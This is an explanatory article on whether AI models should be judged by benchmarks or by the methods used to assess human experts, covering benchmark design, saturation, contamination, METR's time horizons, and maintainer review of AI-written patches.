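# Should AI models be assessed like human experts instead of by benchmarks?

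## What is a benchmark, and how are human experts assessed?

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a fixed scoring rule that researchers use to compare AI models. These models are mostly large language models, the systems behind products such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Developers publish tables of benchmark scores when they announce new versions, and companies often choose a model based on those scores. Some researchers doubt that the scores give buyers enough information. They favour expert-style assessment, which means judging a model by the methods that professions use on people, such as practical exams, review of finished work, peer review or a supervised trial.

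Benchmarking is older than language models. From the mid-1980s, Fred Jelinek at IBM and Charles Wayne at DARPA, the US defence department's research agency, promoted a common framework for measuring progress in speech recognition and machine translation. *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (2021), which recounts this history, defines a benchmark as a dataset and a metric that a community of researchers has adopted as a shared basis for comparison. The metric sums up performance in a single number. A test that only one company runs may be useful to that company, but it can't be used to rank models across the field.

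### From one question to a leaderboard

*MMLU-Pro* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2024) introduced a multiple-choice benchmark of the same name. It has 12,032 questions in 14 disciplines, most with ten answer options. One question is "What is the approximate mean cranial capacity of Homo erectus?" The evaluator's program sends the model a prompt containing five solved questions from the same discipline, with the reasoning written out, followed by the new question and its lettered options. The model writes its own reasoning and ends with "answer is" and a letter. A second program searches the text for that phrase. If it finds nothing, it tries another pattern, and if that fails too, it picks an option at random. Nobody reads the reasoning, and the program only compares the letter with the key and records a one or a zero.

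The average of those ones and zeros is the model's score. GPT-4o, the best of the models that Wang and colleagues tested in 2024, scored 72.6%, or roughly 8,700 correct answers. A leaderboard ranks the models by this score.

An agent task takes longer and leaves the model more freedom. An agent is a model that acts over many steps, and its scaffold is the software that gives it tools, memory and instructions. Terminal-Bench, a widely used benchmark for agents, gives them tasks to do at a computer's command line. Each task has four parts, according to *On Data Engineering for Scaling LLM Terminal Capabilities* (2026): a written instruction, a container (a sealed-off virtual computer with the necessary files), a suite of tests, and a reference solution that proves the task can be done. In the example in Epoch AI's profile of the benchmark, *Terminal-Bench*, the agent receives the output file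 of a Raman spectrometer, an instrument that identifies materials by how they scatter light. The agent must fit two of the peaks in the data, which came from a graphene sample.

The model proposes a command, the scaffold runs it and returns the output, and the model decides what to try next. Artificial Analysis, a company that independently tests models, describes how it runs the current version, Terminal-Bench 4.0, in its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. An agent may take up to 500 steps. When it stops, the tests run in a separate container that it cannot reach, and the task counts as passed only if every test passes. The agent attempts each of the 66 tasks three times, and the model's score is the share of those 198 attempts that succeeded.

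Artificial Analysis then combines this score with eight others in its Intelligence Index, a weighted average in which Terminal-Bench counts for 10%. A model that raises its Terminal-Bench score from 50% to 60% gains one point on the index. The index no longer includes MMLU-Pro. Five of the nine benchmarks now rely at least partly on a model judge, a language model that grades the output of other models, because their answers vary too much for a program to match against a key.

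A benchmark's task set also changes from one version to the next, so scores from different versions are not comparable. For version 4.0, the Terminal-Bench team repaired 19 tasks and removed eight, two of them because every model of the latest generation solved them five times out of five.

Terminal-Bench is far from typical of published benchmarks. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks from leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. Of these, 81.3% scored answers at least partly by exact match with a key, and 13.0% used human ratings. Fewer than one in ten used complete real-world tasks.

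### How professions assess people

In 1990 the American medical educator George Miller criticised medical schools for testing what students knew while neglecting how they would behave with a patient. He arranged clinical competence in four levels: knows, knows how, shows how and does. *Revisiting Miller's pyramid in medical education* (Witheridge, Ferns and Scott-Smith, 2019) matches each level to a kind of assessment. Multiple-choice papers test whether a student knows the material, and essays and clinical problems test whether the student knows how to apply it. In simulations and clinical examinations the student shows how, and only direct observation in a real clinic assesses what the student does.

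Methods from other professions fit the same ladder, if less neatly.

| Method | What happens | Miller's level |
|---|---|---|
| Written examination | Candidates answer set questions, and a key or a marker scores them | Knows, or knows how if the questions pose a problem |
| Oral examination | Examiners question the candidate and follow up on the answers | Knows how |
| Structured interview | Interviewers put the same job-related questions to everyone and score the answers on one scale | Mostly knows how |
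| Practical examination | Candidates move through timed stations while examiners mark a checklist | Shows how |
| Work sample | The candidate does a piece of the job under test conditions | Shows how |
| Supervised practice | A trainee does the real job while a senior colleague watches and can step in | Does |
| Peer review | Others in the field judge a finished piece of work | Does |
| Track record | An employer or board looks at results over years | Does |

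The medical form of the practical examination, the Objective Structured Clinical Examination (OSCE), is nearly a benchmark already. Every student meets the same stations, such as taking a history or examining a patient, and examiners score each student against a standard checklist. A Terminal-Bench task has much the same design, except that a program does the scoring. On Miller's ladder, most MMLU-Pro questions belong at the bottom and Terminal-Bench at the third level. Benchmarks have no close equivalent to the top level, where someone watches real work with real consequences.

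Professions combine the methods in the table. A future doctor sits written papers, then passes the stations, then spends years treating patients under supervision. Employers follow a similar order. Rohit Krishnan, who writes the blog Strange Loop Canon, describes using credentials, standardised tests and past work to check applicants' basic competence, specialist knowledge and command of tools. Their ability to learn and to get on with colleagues is left largely to interviews. Employers often find out whether people can do the job only once they are in it. Standardised tests come early, when there are many candidates and little examiner time, and judgement comes later, for the people who remain. Asking whether AI models should face tests or judgement therefore poses a choice that professions don't make, since they use both.

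### Which methods predict good work

Whether any of these methods is worth using depends on two properties. The first is validity, the degree to which a score supports the conclusion that someone draws from it. Witheridge and colleagues report that Park and colleagues compared the OSCE scores of 65 fourth-year medical students with measures of their diagnostic reasoning and found no correlation. The scores may have fairly measured how the students conducted a consultation, but they did not show how the students reached a diagnosis, because an examiner with a checklist sees the questions a student asks and has to guess at the thinking behind them. The study was small and confined to one school, but benchmarks can have the same problem, and papers that present them often do not examine it. Only 53.4% of the papers reviewed by Bean and colleagues offered evidence that the benchmark measured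 what it was meant to measure.

Reliability is the degree to which an assessment gives the same result when it is repeated or the grader changes. When Wang and colleagues tested models on MMLU-Pro with 24 different prompt wordings, scores varied by about 2%. On MMLU, the older benchmark it extends, they varied by 4–5%, enough to reorder models with close scores. Human graders can differ far more. Two physicians who rate the same AI answer commonly diverge by 30–40% or more, according to *Towards Multi-Method Evaluation of AI in Health* (2026). Low reliability limits validity, because a score that depends on who gave it cannot predict much. But a reliable test can still be invalid if it consistently measures something irrelevant.

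Psychologists have measured how well most of these methods predict people's job performance. This is called validity, and it is usually given as a correlation, where 0 means the method predicts nothing and 1 means it predicts perfectly. For two decades the standard reference was a 1998 summary by Frank Schmidt and John Hunter, which ranked work samples first and gave general cognitive ability a central place. Paul Sackett and three co-authors revised the estimates in 2022, and *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings* (Sackett, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) shows the old and new figures side by side. The last column below gives the level that validity should exceed in about nine out of ten settings.

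| Method | 1998 estimate | 2022 estimate | Exceeded in about 90% of settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structured interview | .51 | .42 | .18 |
| Job knowledge test | .48 | .40 | .23 |
| Work sample | .54 | .33 | .21 |
| General cognitive ability test | .51 | .31 | .13 |
| Unstructured interview | .38 | .19 | −.01 |
| Years of job experience | .18 | .07 | −.07 |

The old figures were too high because of a statistical correction. If an employer hires only high scorers, the people left to study have similar scores, and the correlation between scores and performance looks weaker than it would among all applicants. Researchers adjust the correlation upwards to compensate. But about 80% of the studies had tested existing employees who were not hired using the test, so their results needed little adjustment. Earlier researchers still applied the large correction to them. Sackett and colleagues have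 since lowered the figure for cognitive ability again, to .23.

The table gives some support to expert-style assessment. The methods at the top are specific to a job, while the general ability test, the nearest thing to a broad AI benchmark, does worse. But the second-best method is a knowledge test, which does better than the work sample. Both kinds of interview depend on human judgement, but an interview that asks everyone the same questions and scores the answers on one scale has more than double the validity of a free conversation. On this evidence, an expert's opinion is worth a good deal only if it is collected in a standardised way. Even the best method explains less than a fifth of the variation in performance (.42 squared is about .18).

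It is doubtful how far these methods transfer to machines. Krishnan argues that tests work on people because people are reasonably alike. Someone who knows accounting standards, can balance a set of books and holds a degree can probably do an accountant's job, because these things tend to go together in people. Employers have had a very long time to learn which abilities go together. Krishnan thinks nobody yet has enough data to make the same inference about language models. This objection applies equally to benchmark scores and good interview performances.

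### Replacing benchmarks or adding to them

Some critics of benchmarks want to replace them with expert-style assessment (the replacement view). Others want to use both, and think benchmarks still have their own uses (the complement view).

Ehud Reiter, a computer scientist who works on AI systems that support patients, leans towards replacing benchmarks but stops short of wanting them gone. *Benchmarks distract us from what matters* points out that many popular benchmarks test mathematics problems and difficult science questions, which few people use language models for. Models also produce text that patients find upsetting, and Reiter has tried and failed to get support for a benchmark that measures this. Capabilities without a benchmark then seem unimportant, so nobody builds one for them. Reiter would like more human evaluation and more measurement of real-world impact, but does not expect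 either soon, and in the meantime asks for better benchmark suites that cover what users care about.

Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities*, explicitly promote open-world evaluation as a complement to benchmarks. In this method, an agent attempts a long real-world task once or a few times, and people judge it mainly by reading closely what it did. Kapoor and colleagues concede that this cannot cleanly rank models, since one agent's results may vary more between runs than two agents' results differ from each other. Benchmarks give everyone a shared target under controlled conditions, and they see no substitute for that. *Towards Multi-Method Evaluation of AI in Health* likewise uses benchmarks, model judges and expert review together. Others would rather improve the benchmarks. Matthias Bethge of the University of Tübingen,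 quoted in *How Do You Measure AI?* in Communications of the ACM, proposes "infinity benchmarks", which draw on a constantly growing pool of test items instead of a static set.

Personnel research gives the complement view some support. Sackett and colleagues calculated the validity of every combination of five common selection methods, from one method alone to all five together. The average validity was .47, higher than that of the best single method in their list.

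### A job interview for a model

The best-known version of the proposal comes from Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton School of the University of Pennsylvania. In One Useful Thing's *Giving your AI a Job Interview* Mollick compares choosing a model to hiring. A company would not appoint a vice-president on the strength of a school-leaving test, and it should not pick the model that will advise hundreds of its employees by whether it knows the size of a Homo erectus skull. (The skull question also appears, word for word, in Oxford University Press' *The Human Lineage*, an online textbook quiz, so a model may simply have seen it before.)

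Mollick's interview is more like a work sample than a conversation. A company writes realistic tasks based on its own business and gives them to several models. It runs each task more than once, because a model's answers vary, and has its own experts spend time assessing the results. It repeats this several times a year as new models appear. Mollick cites GDPval, OpenAI's blind comparison of work by professionals and models, as an example of how to do this well.

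Mollick also tried a small interview on judgement. He gave each model a pitch for GuacaDrone, a company that would deliver guacamole by drone, and asked it ten times to rate the idea's prospects from 1 to 10. Mollick thought the idea deserved a 2 at most. Each model's ratings were fairly consistent, but they differed widely between models, with Grok and Microsoft Copilot rating the idea highly and GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 giving lower ratings. If a company asked for such advice thousands of times, its choice of model would steadily push it towards boldness or caution, and MMLU-Pro scores would not reveal that tendency beforehand.

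The ratings were reliable, because repeating the question gave much the same answer. Their validity is harder to establish, because the models rated only one pitch, for delivering guacamole by drone, and the only standard of a good answer was Mollick's own opinion of it. The exercise gives some indication of a model's attitude to risk, but a company would need many pitches whose outcomes it already knew to learn which model gives better business advice.

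Mollick does not want to abolish benchmarks. He grants that together they have real value and seem to track some underlying ability, but he objects that the few robust ones concentrate on mathematics, science, reasoning and coding, so they offer very little to a buyer who cares about writing or business advice. The job interview he proposes is closer to a benchmark than its name suggests. A company that followed his advice to the letter would have a private benchmark: a set of its own tasks, rerun on every new model and scored the same way each time, by experts instead of against an answer key.

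## Can benchmarks still tell the best models apart?

Public scores can help someone choose between the leading models only if those models score differently, and on many benchmarks they no longer do. Researchers call a benchmark saturated when the best models score so close to its maximum that it can't tell them apart. The problem was already familiar in April 2023, when Stanford HAI's *AI Benchmarks Hit Saturation* (2023) reported minimal progress on most of the roughly 50 benchmarks examined for Stanford University's yearly AI Index. On ImageNet, a collection of more than 14 million pictures, the best accuracy was 91% in 2021 and rose by only 0.1 percentage points in 2022.

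### How to measure saturation

A benchmark can still rank models that score high on it, as a large test does when one model scores 99% and the next 95%. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, therefore call a benchmark saturated only if the top models' scores are too close to distinguish statistically and are also near the benchmark's ceiling. If only the first condition holds, they call the benchmark stagnated. In practice the second condition adds little, because they take the best score so far as the ceiling, so top scores that are close together are always close to the ceiling too. Five models stuck at 12% would get a high value on their saturation index, even though they fail most of the test.

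The index compares the gap between the first and fifth models with the noise in their scores. Scores are noisy because a different set of questions, equally hard, would have given slightly different results. The usual measure of this noise is the standard error, which for a score s on n questions is √(s(1−s)/n). Akhtar and colleagues replace n with its square root, which they call the effective test size. With s₁ for the best score and s₅ for the fifth, the formulas are:

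R = (s₁ − s₅) / √[(s₁(1−s₁) + s₅(1−s₅)) / √n]

S = exp(−R²)

If the first- and fifth-ranked models tie, R is 0 and the index S is 1. As the gap between them grows relative to the noise, S falls towards 0. Akhtar and colleagues call saturation high when S is between 0.7 and 0.9, very high when it is 0.9 or above, and low or very low when it is under 0.3.

Suppose the best model scores 94% on a benchmark of 400 questions and the fifth-best scores 91%, a gap of 3 percentage points. If the formula uses the square root of the number of questions, which is 20, the standard error of the gap is √((0.0564 + 0.0819)/20), or about 8.3 points. R is then about 0.36 and S about 0.88, which is high. If the formula uses the full 400 instead, the same scores give a standard error of 1.9 points, an R of 1.61 and an S of about 0.07, which is low.

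The study uses the square root of the number of questions as a compromise, not as an estimate of how noisy the scores are. Its benchmarks range from a few dozen questions to several hundred thousand, and with the full count the largest would look unsaturated even when scores were very close. But the correction is severe. For a gap between 94% and 91% to pass the usual 95% significance test (R of at least 1.96), a benchmark needs about 590 questions by the ordinary formula and about 350,000 by the study's.

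Akhtar and colleagues checked how much this choice matters. When they used the full count, only 11 of their 60 benchmarks (18.3%) kept the same label. The order of the benchmarks from least to most saturated hardly changed, with a rank correlation of 0.92. The index is therefore fairly reliable for judging which of two benchmarks is more saturated, but unreliable for counting how many are saturated.

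The labels can also mislead in the other direction. In the example, the benchmark is labeled "low" even though its R of 1.61 is still below 1.96, which means that even all 400 questions do not reliably separate the first model from the fifth. A buyer would learn more from the gap and its standard error than from the label. Comparing the models question by question would be better still, because it uses the fact that both answer the same questions, which the formula ignores, and can usually detect smaller differences.

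### Which benchmarks saturate

All 60 benchmarks are text-based. Most come from the reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Alibaba published with their models between 2022 and 2025, and each of those had to appear in at least five reports. Of the 60, 29 had high or very high saturation, including 14 in the very high group. "Nearly half" is a rough figure because the labels shift with the formula.

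Akhtar and colleagues then looked for properties that might protect a benchmark.

| Property | Benchmarks compared | Link with saturation |
|---|---|---|
| Age | 1 to 114 months old | Older ones are more saturated |
| Size | A few dozen to several hundred thousand questions | Larger ones are less saturated |
| Secrecy | 4 private, 56 public | None found |
| Answer format | 31 open-ended, 28 closed | None found |
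| Language | 16 multilingual, 44 English-only | Multilingual ones are less saturated, but also younger |
| Templates | 14 built from templates, 46 not | None found |
| Authorship | Expert, crowdsourced or synthetic | Expert-made ones are less saturated at similar ages |

Age and size had the most consistent effects when the researchers put all the properties into one statistical model, but both results call for caution. Of the benchmarks less than two years old, 42.9% were saturated, compared with 54.5% of those older than five years, and this trend was not statistically significant by itself. The effect of size is partly built into the index because the formula includes test size. Given the same gap between models, a larger test always gets a lower value.

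Benchmark developers often keep their questions private to prevent contamination, where test questions end up in a model's training data. Akhtar and colleagues found no sign that this secrecy delays saturation, but they had so few private benchmarks (four) that they could have missed even a large benefit.

The result on answer formats comes from a more even comparison and matters more to the case for expert-style assessment. A common proposal is to make tests more open-ended, so that models have to produce work instead of choosing from a list of answers. In this sample, benchmarks with open-ended answers were about as saturated as those with closed ones, so moving away from multiple choice does not by itself keep a test useful for longer.

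However, the study counts any benchmark where the model writes its own answer as "open-ended", including HumanEval, which asks for short computer programs and checks them automatically. Few professionals would recognise that as a work sample. The study therefore provides little evidence about long pieces of work that experts grade. Greg Burnham, who leads benchmarking at the research organisation Epoch AI, said on its podcast earlier in 2026 that GDPval was close to saturated and that the Remote Labor Index, a set of real freelance jobs, was nowhere near it. Human graders score both, but the freelance jobs were much harder for the models. This suggests, tentatively, that difficulty protects a test from saturation more than the method of grading does.

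Hard benchmarks don't stay hard either. Akhtar and colleagues cited ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles that people find manageable, as an expert-made benchmark that had stayed unsaturated for years. Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that four teams passed 85% on the second version of ARC-AGI in December 2026. The best team scored 91.25%, compared with a winning score of 24.03% a year earlier.

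### Humanity's Last Exam

The best-known attempt to build a test that would last is Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), which the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, made with the data company Scale AI. *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026), the version of the HLE paper in Nature, explains that a harder test was needed because models had scored above 90% on MMLU and similar tests. According to Epoch AI, nearly 1,000 experts from over 500 institutions contributed questions, competing for a prize pool of $500,000. The exam has 2,500 questions in more than 100 subjects, and a quick internet search should not be enough to answer them.

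When Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025) introduced the test in *Humanity's Last Exam*, the best score on the full set was 8%. By 1 April 2025 the top model had scored 18.57% on the text-only questions and the runner-up 13.97%, according to Scale AI's *Humanity's Last Exam (Text Only)* (2025). The margins of error were about 1.5 points, so the exam clearly separated the two even though both got more than four in five questions wrong. In November 2026 Anthropic reported in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* that Claude Fable 5.2 had scored 74.2%.

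The rise from 8% to 74.2% took less than two years. Part of it reflects a change in the conditions, because Claude Fable 5.2 could use tools and the models at launch could not, but most of it surely reflects better models.

The exam's makers have since released HLE-Diamond, a refined set of 1,000 questions. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 68% on it in October 2026, in tests that Artificial Analysis published with version 5 of its Intelligence Index. Artificial Analysis now uses HLE-Diamond in the index and lists both the original exam and GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, as legacy evaluations.

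Better questions may well make the scores more valid, but cutting a test from 2,500 questions to 1,000 makes it worse at separating nearly equal models, and buyers are often choosing between such models. By the standard formula, two models that score around 74% on the full exam must differ by about 2.4 points for the gap to be statistically significant, while two that score around 68% on HLE-Diamond must differ by about 4.1 points.

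### Why METR ran out of tasks

A percentage score cannot go above 100. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates what AI models can do autonomously, avoids this limit by measuring the length of the tasks a model can complete. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the 50% time horizon as the task length at which METR predicts a model will succeed half the time. A task's length is the time a human expert needs to complete it, which is usually several times longer than the model takes.

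To find the horizon, METR first pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt its tasks, and averages the times of those who succeed. It then runs the model six times on each task. Success becomes rarer as the tasks get longer, and METR fits a curve to this decline, which one can write as:

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵇ)

Here p is the chance of success, t is the time the task takes a human, h is the horizon (the task length at which p is one half), and b controls how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. If a model's horizon is two hours and b is 1, the model should succeed on 80% of half-hour tasks and 20% of eight-hour tasks. These percentages are averages across tasks of the same length, and results on individual tasks can differ. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes, and among tasks of roughly that length, it solved a third on every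 attempt, failed another third on every attempt, and had mixed results on the rest.

The scale has no upper limit in principle, but the supply of tasks is limited. METR can only locate the point where a model succeeds half the time if it has enough tasks that the model fails. In January 2026, METR enlarged its suite from 170 tasks to 228 and raised the number that take eight hours or more from 14 to 31. This made the estimates more precise. For Claude Opus 4.5, the upper end of the confidence interval fell from 4.4 times the estimate to 2.3 times.

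The larger suite helped only briefly. Claude Opus 4.6, which METR added to its results that February, succeeded at over 80% of the tasks. Its estimated horizon was about 12 hours, but the confidence interval extended to 60 hours. The same month, METR reported that even the enlarged suite was nearly saturated, and in May it added a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. METR could no longer reliably distinguish a model with a true horizon of 20 hours from one with a horizon of 40. Developers who use such suites to show that a model cannot do something dangerous face the same difficulty.

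METR could write longer tasks, but people would then have to do them. If it wanted 50 new tasks of 32 hours each, with two people attempting every one, the attempts would take 3,200 hours of specialist work, or more than a year and a half for one person working full time. That could easily cost over a million dollars, not including the cost of writing the tasks. METR averages only successful attempts, so each failure would add to the cost. By comparison, GPQA cost about a hundred thousand dollars in total, which many academics found shocking in 2024. New models may also solve the tasks before the human attempts are finished.

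METR has so far relied on estimates of how long people take to complete most of its long tasks. In January it had measured human times for only five of its 31 longest tasks. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran the analysis with the uncertainty in human times included. The speed at which horizons double changed by less than 10% in every variation. The horizons themselves were less certain, because a systematic error in human times as large as the usual difference between two people would change them by a factor of 2.3.

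METR's time-horizon scale is also uneven. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally difficult for AI models, but that difficulty rises steadily with length beyond 30 minutes. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. METR's measure seems good for following the overall trend but weaker for deciding which of two leading models is ahead.

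On 20 November 2026 METR published an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues. The new suite has tasks that METR estimates would take people far longer than those in the old one, along with more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In one open-ended task, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's researchers judged none of them useful. In another, models rated philosophical arguments and did worse than people. METR, which is known for automatically scored tasks, has thus begun to use its own experts as examiners, and models still have plenty of room to improve on the tasks those experts score.

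### Mastered skills and new tests

Akhtar and colleagues call saturation neutral, and point out that near-perfect scores on a valid benchmark may mean that models have mastered the skill. A company that needs only that skill can then buy the cheapest model that has it. This reasoning holds when models tie at 99% on a good test, but not when they tie because the test is too small to show the difference, or too narrow to cover the parts of the skill where they differ.

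Burnham goes further and speaks of "a golden age of benchmarking". He argues on the podcast that more capable models give benchmarks more to measure. GPQA appeared at the end of 2023 and lasted about two years, even as models trained to reason at length arrived. He thinks even a benchmark that models saturate on the day of its release is informative, because it replaces a vague impression of progress with a number. His colleague Tom Adamczewski accepts that benchmarks are getting more expensive but expects their value to rise too, since if every other benchmark were saturated, the one team with a working test would have something very valuable.

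In Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026), Burnham considers the old benchmark design obsolete. It used text-only tasks that experts could finish in a few hours and a program could easily grade. To make tests that still work, he proposes dropping at least one of these features.

Dropping text-only tasks is probably the cheapest way to keep benchmarks able to tell the best models apart. Burnham's team bought a piece of IKEA furniture, photographed the labelled parts and asked models at which step of the manual each part first appears. The best model scored about 40%, while people seemed able to do the task in well under half an hour.

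Longer tasks are harder to build and may not stay difficult for models. Adamczewski developed MirrorCode to be very difficult. In it, a model must rebuild an existing program from its documentation and a copy that it can run but not read. Before the benchmark's release, models had already rebuilt a program with about 16,000 lines of code, which he guesses would take an unassisted engineer several weeks. His best guess was that models would also rebuild the benchmark's largest programs, which had roughly 100,000 lines, if they could run for long enough.

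A test can also go beyond what experts can do. FrontierMath: Open Problems consists of mathematical problems that people have tried and failed to solve, but whose solutions a program can check. Such problems can't become too easy in the usual way, but each one stops being a useful test once its solution is public, because later models may have learned it in training.

The remaining option is to accept work that is hard to grade. Burnham suggests submitting models' work where people already judge each other's, such as law reviews, short-story contests and prizes for the best conference paper. He cites the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, whose official judges marked AI solutions, as an early success. This is expert-style assessment, but Burnham, who builds benchmarks for a living, presents it as one of four ways to continue benchmarking, and the other three need no expert graders.

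Newer benchmarks support his claim that unsaturated tests remain possible. The best model scored just 12% on *GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and Patel, 2026), a benchmark of professional tasks in fields such as chip design, law and biology. But a low top score doesn't guarantee a clear ranking. The benchmark has 206 tasks (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026, *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*). If each counts as one pass or fail, a model at 12% has a statistically significant lead only over models below about 6.5%. The leaders are further apart on the index in Vals AI's *AI Benchmarks for Real-World Tasks*, where the top five models, each from a different developer, ranged from 68.9% to 55.2% in October 2026.

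Stricter scoring can also separate models on easy questions. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) contains 544 prompts that most people find simple, such as counting the coffee mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. The prompts come in families of four close variants. On a single try, the five best models scored between 96% and 98%, a spread that chance could nearly explain. When they had to be right on repeated tries and on all the variants in a family, their scores ranged from 80.5% to 92.4%. Kelly and colleagues chose their original prompts partly because at least one model failed on them, so these figures exaggerate how often models fail simple questions in general. The wider spread is still useful to a company that plans to run the same task thousands of times, because a model that is usually right may need someone to check every answer.

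## What does a benchmark score say about real work?

Even when a benchmark still separates the leading models, a buyer has to decide what its scores mean. SWE-bench Verified, long a standard test of programming ability, consists of 500 problems from 12 open-source software projects. According to Epoch AI, the model receives the original description of a problem and the code as it was before developers fixed it, then writes a patch (a change to the code). One set of tests checks that the patch solves the problem, and another checks that everything that worked before still works. A score of 60% means that the model solved 300 of these problems, which doesn't establish that it could handle 60% of the problems such projects receive.

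Kapoor and colleagues argue that this conclusion can be wrong in either direction, because a score depends on both the ability people care about and peculiarities of the test.

### Why a score can be too high

Contamination is the most familiar reason. Developers train models on vast amounts of text from the web, where popular benchmarks and discussions of them appear. Deleting exact copies doesn't solve the problem. *BAITBENCH* (2026) summarises earlier studies showing that software that looks for matching text misses paraphrased questions, and that models can also pick up answers from datasets derived from a benchmark. A thorough check takes a lot of work. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) compared 1,535 training tasks with 3,251 test items from 12 groups of benchmarks, looking for shared passages, near-duplicates and tasks that meant the same thing in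 different words.

Suppose that 10% of a benchmark has leaked, and that a model gets all the leaked questions right but would otherwise score 60%. Its score rises to 64%. That could change the order of two close models, but it would not make a model that is poor at programming look excellent. Larger leaks can distort scores more. On GSM8K, a popular set of school mathematics problems, models did significantly worse on newly written questions of the same kind, which Bean and colleagues take as a likely sign of contamination.

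A developer can also raise a score without using any test questions, by training the model on thousands of tasks that resemble the test. In *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) do not consider this malpractice, but they show that it distorts comparisons between models that have had different amounts of such training. Kapoor and colleagues think benchmarks encourage this kind of training. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks repeatedly, and the training strengthens whatever earned a good mark. Both reinforcement learning and benchmarks require precisely specified tasks and a program to mark them. Harbor, a leading platform for evaluating agents, is also a training platform.

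Practice of this kind is a problem only if it improves the score more than the work. The evidence on whether it does is mixed. Epoch AI's *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer* (2026) reports that models have improved at puzzles from an undisclosed game, which developers are unlikely to have trained them on. Models also do nearly as well on MirrorCode, the program-rebuilding benchmark, in rare programming languages as in common ones. So they have learned more than the test format. Epoch AI is less sure that the gains extend to tasks whose results are hard to verify, which include much professional work.

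Faulty questions are a weaker reason to think scores are too high, since they can push a score either way. Epoch AI estimates that 5% to 10% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified are wrong, ambiguous or impossible to solve. OpenAI explains that programmers often wrote the tests used in coding benchmarks to check one particular fix, so the tests may reject other working solutions and make models look worse than they are. Lax tests have the opposite effect. If a model scores close to 100% on a benchmark with many unsolvable problems, contamination is a more likely explanation than skill.

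The last reason is that benchmarks leave out most of the disorder of real work. A benchmark task has complete instructions and a definite end. At work, instructions are often vague, circumstances change halfway through, and colleagues apply unwritten standards. METR has measured the effect of one of these differences by having code judged by the people who would have to accept it, instead of by automatic tests.

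### Would maintainers accept the code?

For METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), four maintainers from three of the projects in SWE-bench Verified reviewed 296 patches written by AI models. (A "PR", or pull request, is a proposed change to a project's code, which maintainers "merge" if they accept it.) The patches came from five models released between mid-2024 and late 2025, and 265 had passed the automatic tests. METR did not tell the maintainers whether a person or a model had written a patch. The maintainers either accepted each patch or requested changes and gave a reason.

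METR also mixed in 47 patches by human programmers that the projects had merged years earlier. The maintainers accepted only 68% of these, which gives some idea of how much reviewers' decisions vary. METR therefore treated 68% as full marks, so a model with an acceptance rate of 34% would get an adjusted score of 50%.

On average the five models passed the automatic tests on about 56% of the problems, judging by the study's counts. The maintainers would have merged patches for about 21%, or 32% after the adjustment. METR puts the adjusted gap at 24.2 percentage points, with a standard error of 2.7, so chance is very unlikely to explain it.

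Maintainers rejected some patches for problems with style or project conventions that a programmer could fix quickly. They rejected others for more serious faults, such as breaking other code or not solving the problem. METR also tried a more lenient standard that passed any patch the maintainer thought was more than 80% of the way to being acceptable. The models still scored only about half as high as they did on the automatic tests, so fussy reviewers can't account for most of the gap.

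The exact size of the gap is less certain. The maintainers may have recognised some of the human patches, which would have raised the human acceptance rate and made the models look worse. The models also had only one attempt, whereas human programmers normally revise their work after a review. On the other hand, METR helped the models by asking reviewers to overlook missing tests, which real projects usually require. METR thinks better prompting could fix many of the problems and does not claim that models are incapable of writing acceptable patches. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the gap may be quite different for late-2026 models.

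It is also unclear whether the gap grows over time. The acceptance rate rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than the test score, but with a standard error of 5.5. When METR counted only models that had led the field when they were released, the difference shrank to 4.1 points with a standard error of 12.1, which is no evidence of a trend.

The differences between individual models may matter more to a buyer than the average. GPT-5 passed the tests with almost as many patches as Claude Sonnet 4.5 (61 and 63), but its code quality was substantially worse. Claude Opus 4 passed with 60 patches and the older Claude 3.7 Sonnet with 51, but maintainers would have merged hardly any more of Opus 4's work. Most of the improvement came from patches that passed the tests but failed the review for poor code quality.

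### How well do benchmarks justify their claims?

Most benchmarks are further from real work than SWE-bench Verified, which uses real problems from real projects. Bean and colleagues narrowed 46,114 conference papers to 522 using a keyword search and a language model. Then 29 experts read those papers, kept 445, and examined how each one got from an abstract ability, such as reasoning, to a set of tasks, a score and a claim about what the score meant.

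Most papers (78.2%) defined the ability they set out to measure, but nearly half of those definitions were contested. In 40.7% of the benchmarks, at least some tasks were artificial, such as questions about what the characters in an invented conversation believe. At least 27% relied partly on whatever data was easy to get, which can introduce flaws that are hard to notice. For example, many benchmarks reuse questions from AIME, an American mathematics competition that bans calculators and so uses numbers that make the arithmetic easy. A model's score on AIME would not predict how well it calculates with larger numbers, which are difficult for language models.

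Only 31.2% of the papers compared their benchmark with a more realistic setting, so most offer no such evidence of what a score implies for a job. Only 16.0% used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty to compare models.

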